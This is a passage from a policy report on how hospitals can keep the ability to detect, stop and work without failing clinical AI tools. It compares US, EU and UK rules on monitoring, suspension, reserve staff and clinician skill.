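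At Adventist HealthCare, a committee of 20, including doctors, nurses, lawyers, finance staff and clergy, oversees all decisions about AI, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2025). This range of perspectives should help in choosing a tool, but 20 people can't meet overnight to decide whether to switch one off. Such a committee still needs to give someone on duty the authority to do that.

Ehsan and colleagues propose a broader framework, developed with the radiotherapy staff they studied. It combines early-warning signs of skill erosion, actions to contain it and routines for recovering from it. The framework aims to give workers more power as well as protect the quality of care, and the researchers evaluated it with people in healthcare and software engineering. The year-long study behind it had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much skill such measures would preserve.

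Ehsan and colleagues added a record of who had made earlier decisions and why. They let clinicians see it but not managers, and kept it separate from performance data. These restrictions are worth copying because staff are more likely to admit that they are losing skills if the admission can't end up in their appraisal.

These examples are mostly about choosing tools and training people. It is much harder to find public accounts of hospitals that have set thresholds for when to stop using an AI tool, or that keep spare staff in case one fails.

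### What a small hospital can afford

A small rural hospital can do more than its budget suggests, because several of the safeguards are mainly decisions:

| Safeguard | Alone or shared? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner, error reports, authority to stop | Alone | Takes a few hours a month and needs local knowledge |
| Recording a judgment first | Alone, if the software allows it | Adds seconds per case |
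| Drills | Alone | Needs the hospital's own staff and routines |
| Archived test cases | Shared | One library can serve a whole region |
| Independent reading of a sample | Shared | One hospital sees too few cases |
| Spare staff to read images | Shared | Images can travel |
| Spare staff at the bedside | Alone | A nurse in another town can't examine the patient |
| Contract terms | Shared | A group of buyers has more bargaining power |

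Sharing radiologists works particularly well for mammograms. A hospital that screens 1,000 women a year needs about 1,120 readings with AI and 2,000 without it. If it lost its AI, a radiologist elsewhere could do the extra 880 readings in under 15 hours spread over the year. Even if 14 such hospitals lost the same AI at once, together they would need only about four more hours of reading a week. No single hospital could justify keeping a radiologist in reserve for this, but a regional service could, as long as its radiologists can read mammograms without that AI.

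Bedside skills are harder to preserve because every hospital has to maintain its own. A night nurse in a 20-bed hospital who is unsure whether a patient has sepsis may have no colleague on site to ask. With limited training time, that hospital should prioritize recognizing sepsis over reading mammograms.

The regional service also needs funding. Changaris and Niameh (2026), in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, write that US health systems bear much of the cost of introducing and monitoring AI, and that insurers' billing codes generally don't cover what the AI produces. They expect rural clinics and hospitals that serve poorer patients to struggle most. If each hospital has to pay for checks out of its own savings from AI, those with the smallest savings will check least. A regional health authority, a large insurer or the supplier could fund the service instead, but a supplier that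 does so should not choose the cases or control the results.

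## Do current rules require hospitals to keep this capacity?

Current rules cover part of this capacity, mostly noticing failures. Several call for monitoring AI tools in use, and the European Union's AI Act will require hospitals to suspend use of a high-risk tool if they have reason to think it is dangerous. But neither that Act nor the main American guidance for hospitals, which is voluntary, requires them to test how well clinicians work without AI or to keep enough staff to replace it.

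### Voluntary guidance for American hospitals

The most detailed advice for US hospitals comes from two private organisations: the Joint Commission, the country's largest healthcare accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. In September 2025 they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describes the guidance as non-binding.

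The guidance covers the detection of failures fairly well. It recommends that hospitals regularly validate their tools, check those that drive clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork, and arrange for suppliers to tell them about model updates. But each hospital decides how much checking is enough. A breast screening programme that tested its AI on ten confirmed cancers a year could reasonably say it was following the guidance, although it might take years to detect a decline in the AI's performance.

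The guidance has no explicit instructions on when to stop using a tool or how to work without it. It recommends an incident response plan, but for data breaches and other security incidents. It also warns that overreliance on AI could diminish human judgment, but the training it recommends covers how to use AI properly and not how to stay able to work without it.

CHAI's eight governance playbooks, published on 27 May 2026, go further. CHAI (2026) says more than 150 people working on health AI helped develop them. They cover AI policy, organisational structures, resources, managing a tool from purchase to retirement, risk assessment, data, outside suppliers, and training. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for health centres in New York, advises setting clear criteria for retiring a tool, defining who can override it, and putting exit clauses in contracts. A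 clear rule on overrides would have helped Susan, the nurse with the faulty rota. The presentation's listed topics include staffing for AI governance, but not spare clinical staff or unassisted performance.

One of CHAI's tools relies too heavily on clinician review. It scores an AI product on several risk factors, and rates it low-risk on human oversight if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. But reviewers miss many of an AI's mistakes, so a hospital could rate a product as safer than it is because a busy doctor signs off on every result.

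In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the five areas it covers: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The certification assesses the organisation and does not certify any AI product. Joint Commission officers told Healthcare Dive that a hospital needs some kind of register of the products it uses and has to track changes to them. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) adds that assessors may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses.

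A register would help the one in six US hospitals that were unsure who had developed their models. But a certified hospital has shown only that it manages AI in an organised way, and it could still have too few radiologists to read its scans if the AI stopped working.

The certification's AI standards could become more important if the Joint Commission moved them into its ordinary accreditation, which Medicare accepts as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's own conditions. Most accredited hospitals would then have little choice but to follow them.

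### Rules for record-system outages

American hospitals already have much more specific guidance on working without their electronic health records. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the federal office for health technology, recommends keeping enough paper forms on every ward to last at least eight hours and holding an unannounced drill at least once a year. It also recommends a written policy on when to declare downtime, who is in charge and how everyone will be informed. It recommends training and testing staff on these procedures because many organisations probably have employees who don't know how to work with paper records. This skill gap is an example of never-skilling caused by a technology older than clinical AI.

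ONC does not intend the guide to be used for legal compliance, but labels most of the practices "required", meaning that a federal rule or a condition of taking part in Medicare or Medicaid calls for them. Training and testing staff for downtime has this label, but the yearly drill is ONC's suggestion for how to do it.

These instructions would help if an AI outage took down part of the record system, but not much if the AI failed silently, because nobody would have a reason to declare downtime. They also cover spare equipment much more than spare staff. The guide recommends two days of generator fuel and, for large organisations, a backup site more than 50 miles away, but it makes no similar recommendation for backup radiologists.

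### What the FDA asks of makers

The FDA's guidance on AI is mainly for medical device manufacturers. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. According to the draft, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Almost two years later, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising it and drafting guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

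Later in 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. In the request, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *Request for Comments*, the agency acknowledged that makers test many AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital.

The FDA followed this with a discussion paper on generative AI devices, announced on 18 August (FDA, 2026). The paper contains 26 questions, including some on monitoring after sale, and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to the law firm Katten, it raises the possibility that makers will have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. Such monitoring would have been useful in February 2026, when a change to a language-model service stopped Microsoft's ambient scribes. The paper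 also suggests assessing these devices somewhat like doctors in training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

None of these papers is binding yet, but the FDA's older reporting rules for medical devices are. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, a US hospital must report it to the manufacturer, and deaths must also be reported to the FDA. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. These rules cover AI only if it is legally a medical device, and ambient scribes generally are not.

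### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives separate duties to the maker of a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale.

Under Article 14, the maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Under Article 26, a hospital using it must:

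- give oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, following the maker's instructions
- suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities if there is reason to think it presents a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These are the clearest duties anywhere on stopping an AI tool. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, though, because a faulty reminder to order thyroid tests at Brigham and Women's Hospital went unnoticed for more than three years.

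The Act does not require a hospital to be able to continue its work after it suspends a tool. A hospital that switched off its image-reading AI and then left scans unread for a month would meet this duty, though it might well break others.

The Act is ambiguous about whether hospitals must preserve clinicians' skills. Clinicians need to be able to read scans to check an AI that clears them as normal, so a strict regulator could argue that hospitals must preserve that skill. But the Act sets no test of unassisted performance, and a hospital could argue that a training course on the software is enough.

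These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year. On either timetable, they did not yet apply to hospitals using AI medical devices in December 2026.

### The UK

The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, is still working out its approach to AI. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators met at a conference in Boston in October 2026 and discussed their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI.

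AI that counts as a medical device comes under the general device rules. Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. England's clinical-safety standard for health software, DCB0160, requires hospitals to have a named clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. The officer is close to the named owner every tool needs, but it is up to each hospital to identify hazards such as "staff can no longer do this without the software".

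### The comparison

| Document | Who it covers | Binding? | Detecting failure | Stopping the tool | Working without it | Keeping skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals | No | Yes | Not explicitly | No | No |
| CHAI playbooks | Hospitals | No | Yes | Yes | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic |
| Joint Commission certification | Hospitals | No | Yes | Not a listed area | Not a listed area | Not a listed area |
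| ONC outage guide | Hospitals | No, but it points to binding rules | Outages only | For record systems | For record systems | Paper procedures only |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Makers | No | Yes | Makers should respond to changes | No | No |
| US device-reporting rules | Makers and hospitals | Yes | Mostly after harm | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Makers and hospitals | Yes, but not yet for medical devices | Yes | Yes | No | Only competence to oversee the AI |
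| British device-monitoring rules | Makers | Yes | Yes | Makers must correct faults | No | No |

None of these documents sets a standard for how well an individual clinician must perform without AI. The closest is an older US mammography rule, which requires radiologists to read at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified. So regulators have long accepted that a skill needs regular use. But the rule only counts examinations, so a radiologist can meet it even if every image has AI marks on it.

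The rules require no reserve capacity apart from the generators and backup computers. The device rules provide some central reporting, but they work best when somebody can connect a particular injury to a particular device. If an AI tool starts missing more cancers, each late diagnosis looks like an ordinary missed cancer, so nobody has an obvious reason to file a report. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to send confidential reports to an independent body, as hospitals already can through ECRI's network, but want reporting to stay voluntary to avoid a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation.

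### Should the rules demand more?

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) argues for stronger rules, including mandatory monitoring after installation. It identifies four gaps in US regulation: monitoring after sale, fairness, accountability, and hospitals' unequal capacity to govern AI. Its evidence is thin, because the systematic review found only 22 eligible studies. But a voluntary scheme has a weakness, because the hospitals most likely to join are those that already manage their AI well.

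Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is true of a bad model update, which a supplier can test once for hundreds of hospitals. But a supplier may not know that one hospital's laboratory has changed its units, and it can't know how many of that hospital's radiologists could still cope without the software, so the hospital has to remain responsible for checking both.

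The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, which have an interest in light rules, but it also supports stricter treatment for devices that act more independently or could do more harm when wrong. The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, with competing advice.

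The most serious objection to imposing heavy duties on hospitals is that they would keep AI out of the poorer ones. CHAI's presentation lists the problems of community health centres: small compliance teams, high staff turnover, and little power to negotiate with suppliers. The Joint Commission changed its certification for this reason. It had considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that it dropped the idea because some hospitals have so few staff that the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. He gave the example of a clinic in Oklahoma that buys an AI ultrasound machine because it needs ultrasound. If a rule required seven specialists to approve the purchase, the clinic's patients might have no ultrasound.

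This is a good argument against elaborate committees but a weaker one against basic safety duties. Patients at that clinic are at least as exposed to a faulty machine as patients in a large hospital, and they probably have fewer specialists nearby to notice the fault.

Rules can also set different requirements for different hospitals. ONC's outage guide recommends a remote backup site for large organisations that provide care around the clock, but for small clinics it suggests a mobile internet connection that can run a cloud-based record system. An AI rule could similarly require every hospital to name someone who can stop each tool, to write down how staff will work without it, and to calculate whether it has enough people to do so. These steps take very little time. Testing unassisted performance takes far longer, around 33 hours of reading per round in the earlier mammography example,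 so a regulator could require it only of large programmes or pay for a regional service to do it.

The duty to keep reserve staff is the hardest to write into law. A small hospital with no radiologist can't keep one in reserve, so a rule requiring one would stop the hospital from using AI to read images. It would be fairer to let the hospital meet the duty by contracting with another provider, as long as that provider could still read the images if both lost access to the same AI.
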